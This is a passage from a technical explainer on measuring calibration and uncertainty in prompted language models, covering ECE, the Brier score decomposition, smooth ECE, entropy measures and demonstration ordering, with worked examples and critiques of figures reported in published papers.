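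The model from the first section, which always outputs a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time, has an ECE of 0 but an AUROC of only 0.5. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that anyone can push ECE towards zero by replacing every confidence with the average accuracy, which is the only number the developer needs to know.

Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, applied Platt scaling to Llama 3.1 8B's answers to trivia questions. Platt scaling converts raw scores into probabilities using a slope and an offset fitted on held-out data. The scaled scores had an ECE of 0.013, but their AUROC was 0.495, so they separated right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing. Their Brier score was 0.249, about what a program would get by always reporting 0.5 on questions it gets right half the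 time.

A low ECE is even easier to get on easy tasks. If a model is right 97% of the time and always reports 0.99, its ECE is 0.02. Wang and colleagues warn about this case in their appendix but still use ECE as their measure of calibration.

The Brier score does better because it also rewards informative confidence. Group the predictions by confidence, so that group *k* has $n_k$ of the *N* predictions, confidence $p_k$ and accuracy $a_k$, and write $\bar{a}$ for the overall accuracy. The Brier score for the chosen label then splits exactly into three parts:

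$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{a}(1-\bar{a})}_{\text{baseline}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - \bar{a})^2}_{\text{informativeness}}$$

Miscalibration is ECE with the gaps between confidence and accuracy squared. The baseline is the score for always reporting the overall accuracy as the confidence. Informativeness measures how much accuracy differs between groups, and a larger value lowers the score. The split into these three terms is only approximate if the groups are bins that contain a range of confidences.

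The three invented models from the first section, all right 70% of the time, show how it works:

| Confidence | Miscalibration | Baseline | Informativeness | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.70 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.210 |
| 0.90 or 0.50 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.170 |
| 0.99 or 0.59 | 0.008 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.178 |

The overconfident model in the last row loses 0.008 for its miscalibration but gains 0.04 for separating good answers from doubtful ones.

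The baseline Brier score depends on accuracy, which makes Brier scores hard to compare between tasks. The baseline is highest at 50% accuracy and falls as accuracy moves towards 0% or 100%, so a model that is nearly always wrong can get a good Brier score if its confidence is low. For example, among the 15 languages Zhou and colleagues tested, LLaMA 3 had its worst ECE in Chinese, at 41.94%. Yet its Brier score in Chinese, 19.56%, was the second best of the 14 non-English languages, behind Yoruba's 19.43%.

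The model answered 23.1% of the Chinese questions correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Zhou and colleagues argue that in this situation the Brier score rewards low confidence on answers that are mostly wrong, while ECE detects the mismatch between confidence and accuracy. They advise against interpreting calibration measures where accuracy is at or below chance.

In Chinese, where accuracy is 0.231, a model that always reported a confidence of 0.231 would get a Brier score of 0.178. The model's actual score of 0.196 is worse than this baseline. In English, the corresponding baseline is 0.237, and the model does better, with a score of 0.176. Comparing each Brier score with its own baseline ranks the two languages correctly.

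The ECE of 41.94%, however, conflicts with other figures in the same paper. Mean confidence in Chinese was 22.2% on right answers and 23.6% on wrong ones. The average gap between confidence and correctness on a single prediction is then 0.231 × 0.778 + 0.769 × 0.236 = 0.361, so ECE cannot exceed 36.1%. Mistral's results in Bengali fail one of the checks from the previous section, because the ECE of 49.70% exceeds the square root of the Brier score, which is 34.2%.

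A likely explanation is that the code averaged the bins without weighting them by size. Mistral got 0.1% of the Bengali questions right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin is roughly the bin's confidence. If all ten bins were in use, their unweighted average would be about 50%, almost exactly the published figure. In that case, the Chinese result is weak evidence of how ECE and the Brier score differ, and mainly shows why the code needs checking.

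### Errors that cancel across prompts

Suppose a researcher tests two prompts on the same number of cases. Both give every answer a confidence of 0.8, but one is right 60% of the time and the other 100%. Each has an ECE of 0.2. If the researcher pools the predictions, accuracy at confidence 0.8 is 80%, so ECE is 0.

If the bins are the same, pooling prompts never makes ECE larger than the average of their separate ECEs, weighted by number of cases, but it can make ECE much smaller, as it does here. Pooling languages, subjects or labels can lower ECE in the same way, as happened with the biased sentiment prompt in the first section.

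Whether the pooled figure is wrong depends on its use. If a system picks one of the two prompts at random for each case, and the user doesn't know which, then 0.8 is the right confidence. But a developer usually chooses one prompt and keeps it. With either of these two, the confidence will be off by 0.2.

The remedy is to compute ECE for each prompt and then average the results, as Zhou and colleagues do for languages. The spread between prompts is also worth reporting, since an average of 0.1 could come from ten mediocre prompts or from a mixture of good and terrible ones.

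Reporting ECE separately for each prompt makes the estimates noisier. Splitting 3,000 cases among ten prompts leaves 300 for each, which raises the noise floor in the earlier example from 0.018 to 0.058. Averaging over prompts does not lower the floor, because each prompt's ECE is biased upwards. The debiased estimator is therefore more important for per-prompt results than for pooled ones.

The Brier score avoids part of the problem. Because it is an average over single predictions, pooling equal numbers of cases gives the mean of the separate scores. The two prompts score 0.28 and 0.04, and the pooled score is 0.16. But the miscalibration component of the score does not average in this way. It is 0.04 for each prompt and zero for the pooled data.

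### Smooth ECE

A deeper flaw of ECE, which binning partly hides, is that a tiny change in confidence can change it greatly. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.500 and gets half of them right. Its ECE is 0. If its confidence were instead 0.499 on every wrong answer and 0.501 on every right one, its ECE under the exact definition, which uses no bins, would be 0.499. Ten equal-width bins give the same result because they have an edge at 0.5, which separates the right answers from the wrong ones. Fifteen equal-width bins have no edge there, so the ECE they give stays at 0.

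Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, proposed a standard that does not jump. They define a model's distance from calibration as the smallest average change in its confidences that would make it perfectly calibrated:

$$\text{distance}(p) = \min_{q \text{ calibrated}} \mathbb{E}\,|\,p(x) - q(x)\,|$$

In the example, moving every confidence back to 0.500 makes the model calibrated, so its distance from calibration is at most 0.001. This distance cannot exceed the exact ECE, because replacing each confidence with the true accuracy at that confidence calibrates the model, and the average change equals the ECE. But a much smaller average change may also be enough, as it is here.

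The distance is hard to measure directly because, as *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) explains, it depends on the inputs themselves, while calibration tests normally use only confidences and outcomes. A closely related version needs only those. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) describes it as an earth-mover distance, which is the least total movement of predictions along the confidence scale, with their outcomes fixed, that leaves the predictions at each confidence level calibrated.

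Błasiok and colleagues call a measure consistent if powers of the distance from perfect calibration bound it from above and below, so that the measure is small exactly when the distance is small. ECE fails this test because a slight change in confidences can make it jump. They also proved that no measure computed from confidences and outcomes alone can in general do better than a quadratic approximation, in which a distance of 0.01 might appear as 0.1.

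Smooth ECE is a consistent measure that keeps most of the familiar calculation. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, replace the bins with a moving average:

1. For each prediction, subtract the confidence $p_i$ from the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer at 0.8 gives −0.8 and a right one gives +0.2.
2. At each point *t* on the confidence scale, add up these differences with weights from a bell curve centred on *t*. Predictions with confidence near *t* count a lot and distant ones hardly at all.
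3. Take the absolute value of the total at each point, and integrate over the scale.

In symbols, with $K_\sigma$ for a bell curve of width σ,

$$\text{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \left|\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_\sigma(t, p_i)\,(y_i - p_i)\,\right| dt$$

The curve folds back at 0 and 1, so that no weight falls off the ends of the scale.

A wider curve lets more errors cancel, so the result shrinks as the width, σ, grows. Błasiok and Nakkiran use the one width at which the result equals σ, so the user doesn't have to choose a setting. They provide the method in a Python package called relplot.

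For the model with confidences of 0.499 and 0.501, this gives a smooth ECE of about 0.02. That is well above the distance of 0.001, as the quadratic limit allows, but far below 0.499. It also changes gradually if the confidences move a little further.

The package draws a reliability diagram with a smooth curve instead of separate points. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) uses such diagrams for language models and adds a cross at the mean confidence and mean accuracy. The cross's vertical distance from the diagonal is the lower limit on ECE from the previous section. The paper sets the curve's kernel width to 0.05, so its diagrams still depend on a chosen width. Tygert and Xu, in *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions*, ask how to choose the width of a bin or kernel, and consider plots of cumulative differences between predictions and outcomes instead.

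Smooth ECE removes the dependence on bin edges and bin counts, but how much this matters in practice is less clear. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, 2024) compared binned ECE with another smoothed version on trained image classifiers and found that the two gave similar values. Image classifiers, however, spread their confidences over a continuous range. Smoothing is more useful for a language model that keeps answering 90, 95 or 100, because those confidences fall exactly on the edges of the usual bins.

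Smooth ECE helps with small samples but is still biased, because it also takes the absolute value of a noisy quantity. If a calibrated model gives all 300 answers a confidence of exactly 0.8, smooth ECE is the absolute difference between overall accuracy and 0.8, which averages 0.018. ECE with ten equal-count bins would average 0.058. When confidences are spread along the scale, each point on the curve relies on fewer answers, so the noise is greater.

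Smooth ECE does not detect uninformative confidence. A model that always reports its average accuracy as its confidence has a smooth ECE of zero. The rescaled Llama 3.1 answers had an AUROC of 0.495, close to chance, but their smooth ECE was 0.013, the same as their ordinary ECE. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) therefore adds a measure of informativeness to the reliability diagram. Smooth ECE plots lack this measure, which made the paper's comparison of two recalibration methods for image classifiers much harder to read from them.

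Smoothing also doesn't help when prompts are pooled. Suppose two prompts both give a confidence of 0.8, but one is right 60% of the time and the other 100%. Accuracy minus confidence then averages −0.2 for the first and +0.2 for the second. Because both differences occur at the same confidence, they cancel at every smoothing width, so each prompt still needs its own smooth ECE.

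## What entropy measures in a prompted prediction

Unlike ECE, Shannon entropy uses only the model's own probabilities, and it has a value for each single case. If $q(y)$ is the rescaled probability of label *y* for one input,

$$H(q) = -\sum_{y \in L} q(y)\,\log q(y)$$

Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, builds this formula from surprisal, $-\log q(y)$, which is near zero for a label with probability close to 1 and large for an unlikely label. Entropy is the average surprisal of the labels, weighted by their probabilities. A label with probability zero adds nothing.

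Logarithms in base 2 give entropy in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats. One nat is 1.443 bits. Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, log *C*, when all *C* labels are equally likely. The maximum is 1 bit (0.693 nats) for two labels and 2 bits (1.386 nats) for four, so an entropy of 1 bit means an even split on a two-label task but only half the possible uncertainty on a four-label task. Dividing by log *C* puts both tasks on a scale from 0 to 1.

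For a review with label probabilities (0.9, 0.1), entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits. For (0.6, 0.4), it is 0.6 × 0.737 + 0.4 × 1.322 = 0.971 bits. The second figure is close to the maximum of 1 bit because entropy changes little near an even split. At a confidence of 0.7 it is still 0.881 bits, so entropy can be close to the value for guessing even when the model clearly prefers one label.

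With two labels, entropy adds no information beyond confidence. If the chosen label has probability *p*, the other has 1 − *p*, and entropy falls steadily as *p* rises from 0.5 to 1, so sorting cases by entropy gives the reverse of sorting them by confidence.

With three labels, entropy adds information to confidence. The distributions (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same confidence, but their entropies are 0.971 and 1.371 bits, the lowest and highest values possible for three labels at that confidence. The two measures can also rank predictions differently by uncertainty. The distribution (0.5, 0.5, 0) has lower confidence than (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), but also lower entropy, at 1 bit.

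Entropy doesn't depend on what the labels mean. On a rating scale from 1 to 5, a prediction split evenly between 4 and 5 has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does one split evenly between 1 and 5. Katz tested Qwen2.5 models on such scales and also plots the surprisal of every point, which distinguishes the two cases.

### Low entropy can be undeserved

Swapping the probabilities of two labels leaves entropy unchanged. In a two-label task, a model that always gives 0.9 to the right label has the same entropy, 0.469 bits, as a model that always gives 0.9 to the wrong one.

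Entropy can also change when accuracy does not. Temperature scaling adjusts probabilities with a single number *T*:

$$q_T(y) = \frac{q(y)^{1/T}}{\sum_{y' \in L} q(y')^{1/T}}$$

A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution. Setting *T* = 0.25 raises each probability to the fourth power, so 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.1296 and 0.0256. Rescaling them to sum to one gives about 0.835 and 0.165.

Suppose a model gives (0.6, 0.4) on every case and is right 60% of the time. Its ECE is 0. Sharpening the probabilities to about (0.835, 0.165) leaves every predicted label the same, so accuracy stays at 60%. Entropy falls from 0.971 to about 0.65 bits, which looks like an improvement, but ECE rises to about 0.235.

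Entropy is more useful when correct labels are available, because it can then be compared with NLL. Average entropy is the NLL the model would have if its probabilities were correct, so the two are equal whenever the whole distribution is calibrated. In this example, both are 0.971 bits before sharpening, but afterwards average entropy is 0.65 bits and NLL is 1.20 bits. An NLL well above average entropy suggests overconfidence. Equal values don't prove calibration, since overconfidence on some cases can offset underconfidence on others.

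Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces*, report figures that show both the value and the limits of entropy. They asked GPT-4o to identify the writer's native language for each of 450 English essays, choosing from nine languages and "Other". They then had a smaller model paraphrase the essays, which removed many of the clues.

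| Essays | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Mean entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.9% | 92.4% | 0.22 |
| Minimal corrections by people | 85.1% | 86.9% | 0.37 |
| Free correction by a language model | 64.9% | 73.5% | 0.76 |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 28.7% | 56.4% | 1.20 |

Entropy rose as the task became harder, so it was a correct warning sign that required no labels. But confidence fell much less than accuracy. The gap between them grew from 3.5 to 27.7 percentage points, so ECE on the paraphrased essays was at least 0.277. Someone who saw only the last column would know that the model had become less certain, but not that it was still far too confident.

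High entropy has the same ambiguity. In *Enhancing In-context Learning via Linear Probe Calibration*, Abbas, Zhou and colleagues (2024) treat the high entropy of GPT-2's predictions as a sign of unreliability, but concede that low entropy does not always imply high accuracy. An average entropy close to 1 bit on a two-label task is appropriate if the model is right 55% of the time, but means the model is badly underconfident if it is right 90% of the time.

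### Label entropy and vocabulary entropy

The examples so far use label entropy, which covers only the allowed answers. Papers also report vocabulary entropy, which covers every token the model could produce next and can differ greatly from label entropy.

The first section's film review had raw probabilities of 0.21 for "Positive", 0.14 for "Negative" and 0.65 for other tokens. After rescaling to (0.6, 0.4), label entropy is 0.971 bits. If the 0.65 is spread evenly over 13 other tokens, vocabulary entropy is 3.68 bits. Writing *m* for the total probability of the labels, here 0.35, vocabulary entropy splits exactly into three terms:

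$$H_{\text{vocab}} = \underbrace{H(m,\,1-m)}_{0.93} + \underbrace{m\,H_{\text{labels}}}_{0.34} + \underbrace{(1-m)\,H_{\text{other}}}_{2.41}$$

The first term measures uncertainty about whether the next token will be a label, and the last measures uncertainty among the other tokens. Only 0.34 of the 3.68 bits comes from the choice between Positive and Negative. If a demonstration leads the model to answer with one of the two labels, *m* rises to nearly 1 and vocabulary entropy drops to about 0.97 bits, even if the relative probabilities of Positive and Negative stay the same.

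Papers do not always specify which entropy they report, but the number of labels can show which it is. With *C* labels, label entropy cannot exceed log *C*, so its average over many cases cannot either. For LLaMA-30B without demonstrations, *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* reports an average entropy of 3.920 on AGNews, which has four labels. The limit is 1.386 nats or 2 bits, so this must be vocabulary entropy. The same holds for DBPedia, a set of encyclopedia entries with 14 labels, where the reported entropy of 4.105 exceeds the limit of 2.639 nats or 3.807 bits.

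A value below log *C* settles nothing. With one demonstration, the AGNews figure is 0.650, which could be either kind of entropy. When a paper also reports mean confidence $\bar{p}$ over rescaled labels, there is a tighter limit:

$$\text{mean label entropy} \;\leq\; H(\bar{p},\,1-\bar{p}) + (1-\bar{p})\log(C-1)$$

The right-hand side is the entropy when the labels that were not chosen share the remaining probability equally. For that AGNews figure, mean confidence is 0.821 and the limit is 0.667 nats, so 0.650 is within it. On CB, a three-label task about whether one statement follows from another, the one-demonstration entropy is 1.266 and confidence is 0.566. The limit is 0.985 nats, so 1.266 cannot be label entropy in nats, but it would be within the limit of 1.421 bits. A paper should therefore give both the unit and the set of outcomes.

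Label entropy, like rescaled confidence, leaves out *m*. Katz compares label entropy to a forced-choice experiment, in which the subject must pick one of the listed options. Vocabulary entropy includes information about *m* but mixes it with everything else. Reporting label entropy alongside *m* keeps the two separate.

### Entropy across several prompts

A user can run the same input through several prompts, for instance with different demonstrations, and average the label probabilities. Uluslu and colleagues did this with three random orders of the answer options. The entropy of the averaged prediction then has two sources, because each prompt may be uncertain and the prompts may disagree. For *J* prompts with predictions $q_1, \dots, q_J$ and average $\bar{q}$,

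$$H(\bar{q}) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} H(q_j)}_{\text{average entropy}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{y \in L} q_j(y)\log\frac{q_j(y)}{\bar{q}(y)}}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

Disagreement is never negative, and it is zero only if all the prompts give the same distribution. It equals the mutual information between the answer and the choice of prompt, which is how much knowing the prompt would reduce uncertainty about the answer.

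If one prompt gives (0.9, 0.1) and another gives (0.1, 0.9), the average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each prompt's prediction has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so the remaining 0.531 bits come from disagreement between the prompts. If both prompts give (0.5, 0.5), the average also has an entropy of 1 bit, but none of it comes from disagreement. The averaged prediction is the same in both cases, even though each prompt in the first case strongly favors one answer.

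Many researchers call the two parts aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, terms from statistics. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, as when a review is itself ambiguous, and more information about the task cannot remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more examples or a better model could reduce it.

Ling, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for In-Context Learning of Large Language Models*, applied the split to prompted classification. For each input, they drew several sets of demonstrations and used beam search, which follows the most probable continuations, to collect ten outputs per set. They combined the probabilities of the label tokens into one distribution per set, then computed the average entropy of these distributions and the disagreement among them. They called the disagreement aleatoric because the demonstrations are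 data, and the average entropy epistemic because they attributed it to the model and its settings.

The following year, *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (Jayasekera, Si et al., 2025) used the names the other way round. It treats demonstrations as evidence about an unknown task. When several tasks fit the demonstrations, they predict different answers, and further demonstrations would narrow the choice. Disagreement between plausible tasks is therefore epistemic, while the average entropy that remains once the task is known is aleatoric. This is also the usual convention outside prompting. Because papers use the names differently, the formula is a more reliable guide to which quantity a paper reports.

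Ling and colleagues tested how well each part predicted mistakes, using Llama-2 models of three sizes on five classification tasks, with two ways of choosing demonstrations. Average entropy had a higher AUROC than disagreement in 26 of the 30 settings, with values from 0.512 to 0.851. A baseline that used the entropy of all generated tokens, including those unrelated to the label, scored between 0.362 and 0.588 and did worse than guessing in 16 settings. This is a strong reason to measure entropy only on the tokens that carry the answer, although their method also averaged over demonstration sets, which may account for some of the gain.

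Another of their experiments also weakens the case for these names. They gave Llama-2 13B an emotion-labelling task with demonstrations from CoLA, a set of grammar judgments, and tested how well each part detected the mismatch. Average entropy had an AUROC of 0.941, while disagreement had only 0.607. Under their own naming, unsuitable demonstrations should have mainly increased disagreement. The usual naming predicts the same, because suitable demonstrations would remove this uncertainty. The irrelevant demonstrations may have left the model equally unsure under every prompt, so that it gave a similar, nearly flat distribution each time.

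The equation holds for any collection of prompts, but Jayasekera and colleagues point out that the Bayesian interpretation of its parts as kinds of uncertainty assumes exchangeability. This means that the order of the demonstrations doesn't affect the probabilities. Language models often violate this assumption, so shuffling the demonstrations can make predictions disagree even though the evidence about the task is the same.

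Their method tries to reduce this problem and also avoids having to list the plausible tasks:

1. Average the model's predictions over several shuffled orders of the demonstrations, and compute the total entropy.
2. Choose an extra input and have the model predict its label.
3. Add the extra input to the prompt with each possible label in turn. Compute the entropy of the original prediction each time, and average these values using the probabilities from step 2.
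4. Try different extra inputs and keep the lowest average.

Suppose the model predicts (0.5, 0.5) for the original input and assigns equal probability to two labels for the extra input. Adding the extra input to the prompt with one label changes the original prediction to (0.9, 0.1), and adding it with the other changes it to (0.1, 0.9). Entropy falls from 1 bit to an average of 0.469 bits. If the model behaves like a consistent Bayesian reasoner, the irreducible part is at most 0.469 bits and the reducible part is at least 0.531 bits. The method also discards extra inputs for which the average prediction differs too much from the original one, since the two would be equal for a consistent reasoner. Shuffling and filtering bring the model closer to exchangeability but do not guarantee it.

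Chung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning*, object to methods that vary the inputs or the decoding, because small changes to either can shift a model's predictions unpredictably. They leave the prompt unchanged and add up the activity of a few attention heads that matter for the task. They then inject the resulting vector into a later layer and take the entropy of the new prediction as the aleatoric part. They count the rest of the original entropy as epistemic. In practice they use a single injection, so the original prediction is not an average of the modified ones. The exact identity above therefore no longer applies, and the subtraction can give a negative epistemic part.

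They also point out that earlier studies judged the split by its performance on other tasks, such as detecting false answers, which cannot show whether the two parts are separate. They instead change one source of uncertainty at a time. Flipping some of the demonstrations' labels should raise only aleatoric uncertainty, while rewording the question and inserting odd characters should raise only epistemic uncertainty. In small synthetic tasks, the larger models came close to this pattern, but in the smaller models both parts changed whichever source they changed.

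Even a perfect separation would not show that a prediction is right. If every prompt gives the same wrong label with probability 0.99, average entropy is 0.08 bits and disagreement is zero. Disagreement also depends on which prompts the user tries, and one badly written prompt can raise it for every input.

### Turning entropy into a confidence score

Computing ECE requires an estimated probability that a prediction is correct, so researchers must first convert entropy into one. Several formulas do this, and all of them give lower values as entropy rises, but the values differ greatly between formulas.

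Suppose a two-label model gives probabilities of (0.6, 0.4) on half its cases and is right on 60% of them. On the other half, it gives (0.9, 0.1) and is right on 90%. Its ordinary confidence is then perfectly calibrated.

| Confidence score | Score for (0.6, 0.4) | Score for (0.9, 0.1) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen label | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 1 − *H*/log *C* | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
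| 1/(1 + *H*), in bits | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| 1/(1 + *H*), in nats | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| exp(−*H*), in nats | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.13 |

The model and its answers are the same in every row. AUROC is also the same, because every formula ranks the cases in the same order, but ECE ranges from 0 to 0.47. Switching from bits to nats is enough to halve it. With two labels and entropy in nats, the formula 1/(1 + *H*) never goes below 0.59, so a model that gives (0.5, 0.5) and is right half the time counts as overconfident by 0.09.

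Zhao, Chen and Su (2026) used this formula in *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?*, a study of groups of language models that work on a problem together. Their calibration analysis covers five Qwen3 and Llama 3 models on six benchmarks in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Their *H* is the vocabulary entropy averaged over the tokens of the model's reasoning, not the entropy of a final choice between labels.

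The average ECE over the 30 combinations was 0.391. It was 0.275 for the Qwen models and 0.565 for the Llama models. Average ECE rose with difficulty, from 0.110 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to 0.632 on the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition. The lowest ECE was 0.018, for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, and the highest was 0.899, for Llama 3.1 8B on AIME 2025.

Zhao, Chen and Su caution that 1/(1 + *H*) is not a true probability of being correct, and that its values are not comparable between models with different tokenizers or between tasks of different lengths. They maintain that the relative patterns still hold. But the caution applies to the two main comparisons, because Qwen and Llama have different tokenizers and competition problems need longer solutions than school problems.

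Accuracy also accounts for much of the pattern. When average token entropy is low, the formula gives almost every answer a confidence near 1, so ECE is close to the error rate. The ECE of 0.899 therefore mostly reflects how many AIME problems Llama 3.1 8B got wrong. The result shows that low token entropy was not a sign of correct answers on these problems, but it provides little evidence about how well the model's own probabilities for a final answer would be calibrated.

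Their count of low-entropy mistakes does not use the conversion. They split the answers at the median entropy and found that 14.95% of all answers were both wrong and in the low-entropy half, which means about 30% of the low-entropy answers were wrong. On GAIA, a benchmark that requires models to use tools such as web search, low-entropy mistakes made up 40.77% of all answers, or about 82% of the low-entropy ones. The paper's text gives the GAIA error rate as nearly half of the low-entropy answers, which does not match a split at the median.

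Fitting the conversion from entropy to confidence on labelled data is less arbitrary. This can be done by recording how often the model is right at each level of entropy. The ECE then describes the fitted conversion, not entropy itself. A two-label task needs no conversion, because the probability of the chosen label carries the same information as entropy and is already on the right scale. Free-text answers, where semantic entropy groups different wordings of the same answer, need separate treatment.

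### Choosing the order of demonstrations

Entropy has another use that requires no labelled test data. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, found that the order of the demonstrations could determine whether GPT-2 and GPT-3 models performed well or near chance. With the same four film reviews as demonstrations, some of the 24 possible orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%. Good orders did not carry over from one model to another. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the largest GPT-2 model but 51.6% with the next largest.

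Most of the bad orders had something in common: the model gave nearly every input the same label. Lu and colleagues used this to look for good orders without any correct answers beyond those in the demonstrations:

1. For each order, let the model continue the prompt and write a new example in the same format.
2. Collect the new inputs into a probing set and throw away their labels, which may be wrong.
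3. Run every order on the whole probing set.
4. Score each order by entropy and keep the four with the highest scores.

Lu and colleagues tried two scores for ranking orders of the examples in a prompt. Global entropy (GlobalE) is the entropy of the shares of predicted labels. If an order leads the model to label 9 of 10 probing inputs Positive, its score is 0.469 bits, and if the model labels 6 of 10 Positive, the score is 0.971 bits. GlobalE does not depend on the model's confidence, so an order can have the maximum score even when every prediction has a probability of 0.99. Local entropy (LocalE) is the entropy of the model's label probabilities for each input, averaged over the probing set. Lu and colleagues reasoned that a model that is very confident about every input is probably poorly calibrated.

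GlobalE and LocalE both favour high entropy, whereas Abbas and colleagues treat it as a fault. GlobalE does not conflict with their view, because it measures how much predictions vary across inputs, not how uncertain the model is about any one input. LocalE is harder to justify, because a prompt that makes the model predict (0.5, 0.5) for every input gets the highest possible score, even though its predictions do not depend on the input.

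Across eleven datasets, GlobalE improved results by an average of 13% and LocalE by 9.6%, relative to using all the orders. For the 0.8-billion-parameter GPT-2 on SST-2, mean accuracy was 74.5% over all orders, 81.1% with LocalE and 84.8% with GlobalE. The four best orders, chosen with the correct labels, reached 88.9%. Setting aside half of the four demonstrations as a small test set gave only 75.1%.

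The gains were much smaller for the largest model, GPT-3 175B. It scored 93.9% on SST-2 with or without GlobalE, though it improved from 71.2% to 76.3% on separating subjective from objective sentences. Lu and colleagues describe the method as safe, with a marginal improvement at worst, but some scores fell with GlobalE. GPT-3 175B dropped from 54.4% to 53.2% on five-point sentiment, and the smallest GPT-2 from 49.2% to 46.1% on sorting questions by type.

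GlobalE is also highest when a model predicts every label equally often, which is a poor target when the true shares are unequal. If 90% of messages are harmless, a perfect filter has a GlobalE of 0.469 bits on a representative sample, while a filter that flags half of the messages scores 1 bit and would be ranked higher. The experiments measured accuracy, so they do not show that the chosen orders had better calibrated confidence.

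Later work has mostly kept GlobalE and moved away from LocalE. *LAMPO* (2024), which covers ordered labels such as star ratings, omits LocalE because LocalE depends on the model's internal states and does worse in most cases. GlobalE needs only the predicted labels, so it also works with closed models that do not reveal probabilities.

*Order Matters* (2024), a study of models that handle images as well as text, describes other methods for dealing with demonstration order. One picks the order that gives the shortest code for transmitting the test labels. When the true labels are unknown, the expected length of the best code under the model's own probabilities is the entropy of its predictions, so this method favours low entropy, the opposite of LocalE. Another searches for an order with little prediction bias, and a third avoids the choice by splitting the prompt into parallel prompts with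 one demonstration each.

Entropy isn't needed to choose the order of demonstrations if labelled examples are available. *Order Matters* (2025) tries up to 128 random orders for each set of demonstrations, measures their accuracy on a labelled development set, and keeps the best one. A developer who also cares about confidence could rank the orders by NLL instead of accuracy.

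## How both measures change as examples are added to the prompt

A model's predictions depend on the number of demonstrations in the prompt as well as their order. *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* has the most detailed measurements. Zhang and colleagues tested the 7, 13 and 30 billion parameter versions of LLaMA, a family of base models that Meta released in 2023. They gave each model 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 8 demonstrations on classification and question-answering tasks. They ran every experiment ten times, averaged the results and computed ECE with ten bins.

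They also drew new demonstrations for every test case, so each ECE pools predictions from many prompts. Errors can cancel across prompts, so a developer who uses the same prompt for every input should expect an ECE that is, on average, at least as large as the published one.

### Zero to eight demonstrations

These are the results for LLaMA-30B on film reviews (SST-2), news sorting (AGNews) and CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each.

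| Demonstrations | SST-2 accuracy | SST-2 ECE | AGNews accuracy | AGNews ECE | CommonsenseQA accuracy | CommonsenseQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.607 | 0.083 | 0.370 | 0.261 | 0.356 | 0.048 |
| 1 | 0.930 | 0.163 | 0.830 | 0.043 | 0.589 | 0.232 |
| 2 | 0.940 | 0.139 | 0.817 | 0.049 | 0.608 | 0.290 |
| 3 | 0.961 | 0.126 | 0.810 | 0.067 | 0.675 | 0.253 |
| 4 | 0.964 | 0.112 | 0.821 | 0.049 | 0.644 | 0.283 |
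| 8 | 0.964 | 0.080 | 0.855 | 0.047 | 0.653 | 0.289 |

On SST-2, a single demonstration raised accuracy by about 33 percentage points and nearly doubled ECE. More demonstrations added little accuracy but brought ECE back down to its zero-shot level. Zhang and colleagues report that calibration generally gets worse at first and then improves as demonstrations are added.

Underconfidence accounts for at least 0.093 of the one-shot ECE, as calculated earlier, and by the same calculation at least 0.044 of the ECE with eight demonstrations, so the higher ECE does not mean that the model became overconfident. Accuracy probably jumped with the first demonstration, and confidence took several more to catch up.

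On AGNews, by contrast, ECE dropped sharply with the first demonstration and then hardly changed. Without demonstrations, the model's mean confidence was 0.214 and its accuracy 0.370, so it was also underconfident overall. Those confidences were raw probabilities, so some of the improvement may simply reflect the model learning to answer with a label.

CommonsenseQA has its lowest ECE, 0.048, where its accuracy is also lowest, at 0.356. The model was unsure and usually wrong, which counts as good calibration. Anyone who chose the prompt with the lowest ECE would get wrong answers to nearly two thirds of the questions. The demonstrations for this task also included a written explanation before each answer, so reasoning may account for part of the jump in ECE from zero demonstrations to one, as discussed later in this section.

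Some of the paper's figures conflict. An appendix repeats the LLaMA-30B results on SST-2 with the same accuracies, but gives an ECE of 0.339 with one demonstration, 0.310 with four and 0.287 with eight. Those figures show no lasting recovery. However, ECE does rise and then fall in other models, which makes the main table more believable. On SST-2, it went from 0.038 to 0.142 and then down to 0.064 for LLaMA-7B, and from 0.058 to 0.133 and then down to 0.052 for Mistral-7B, a base model from another company.

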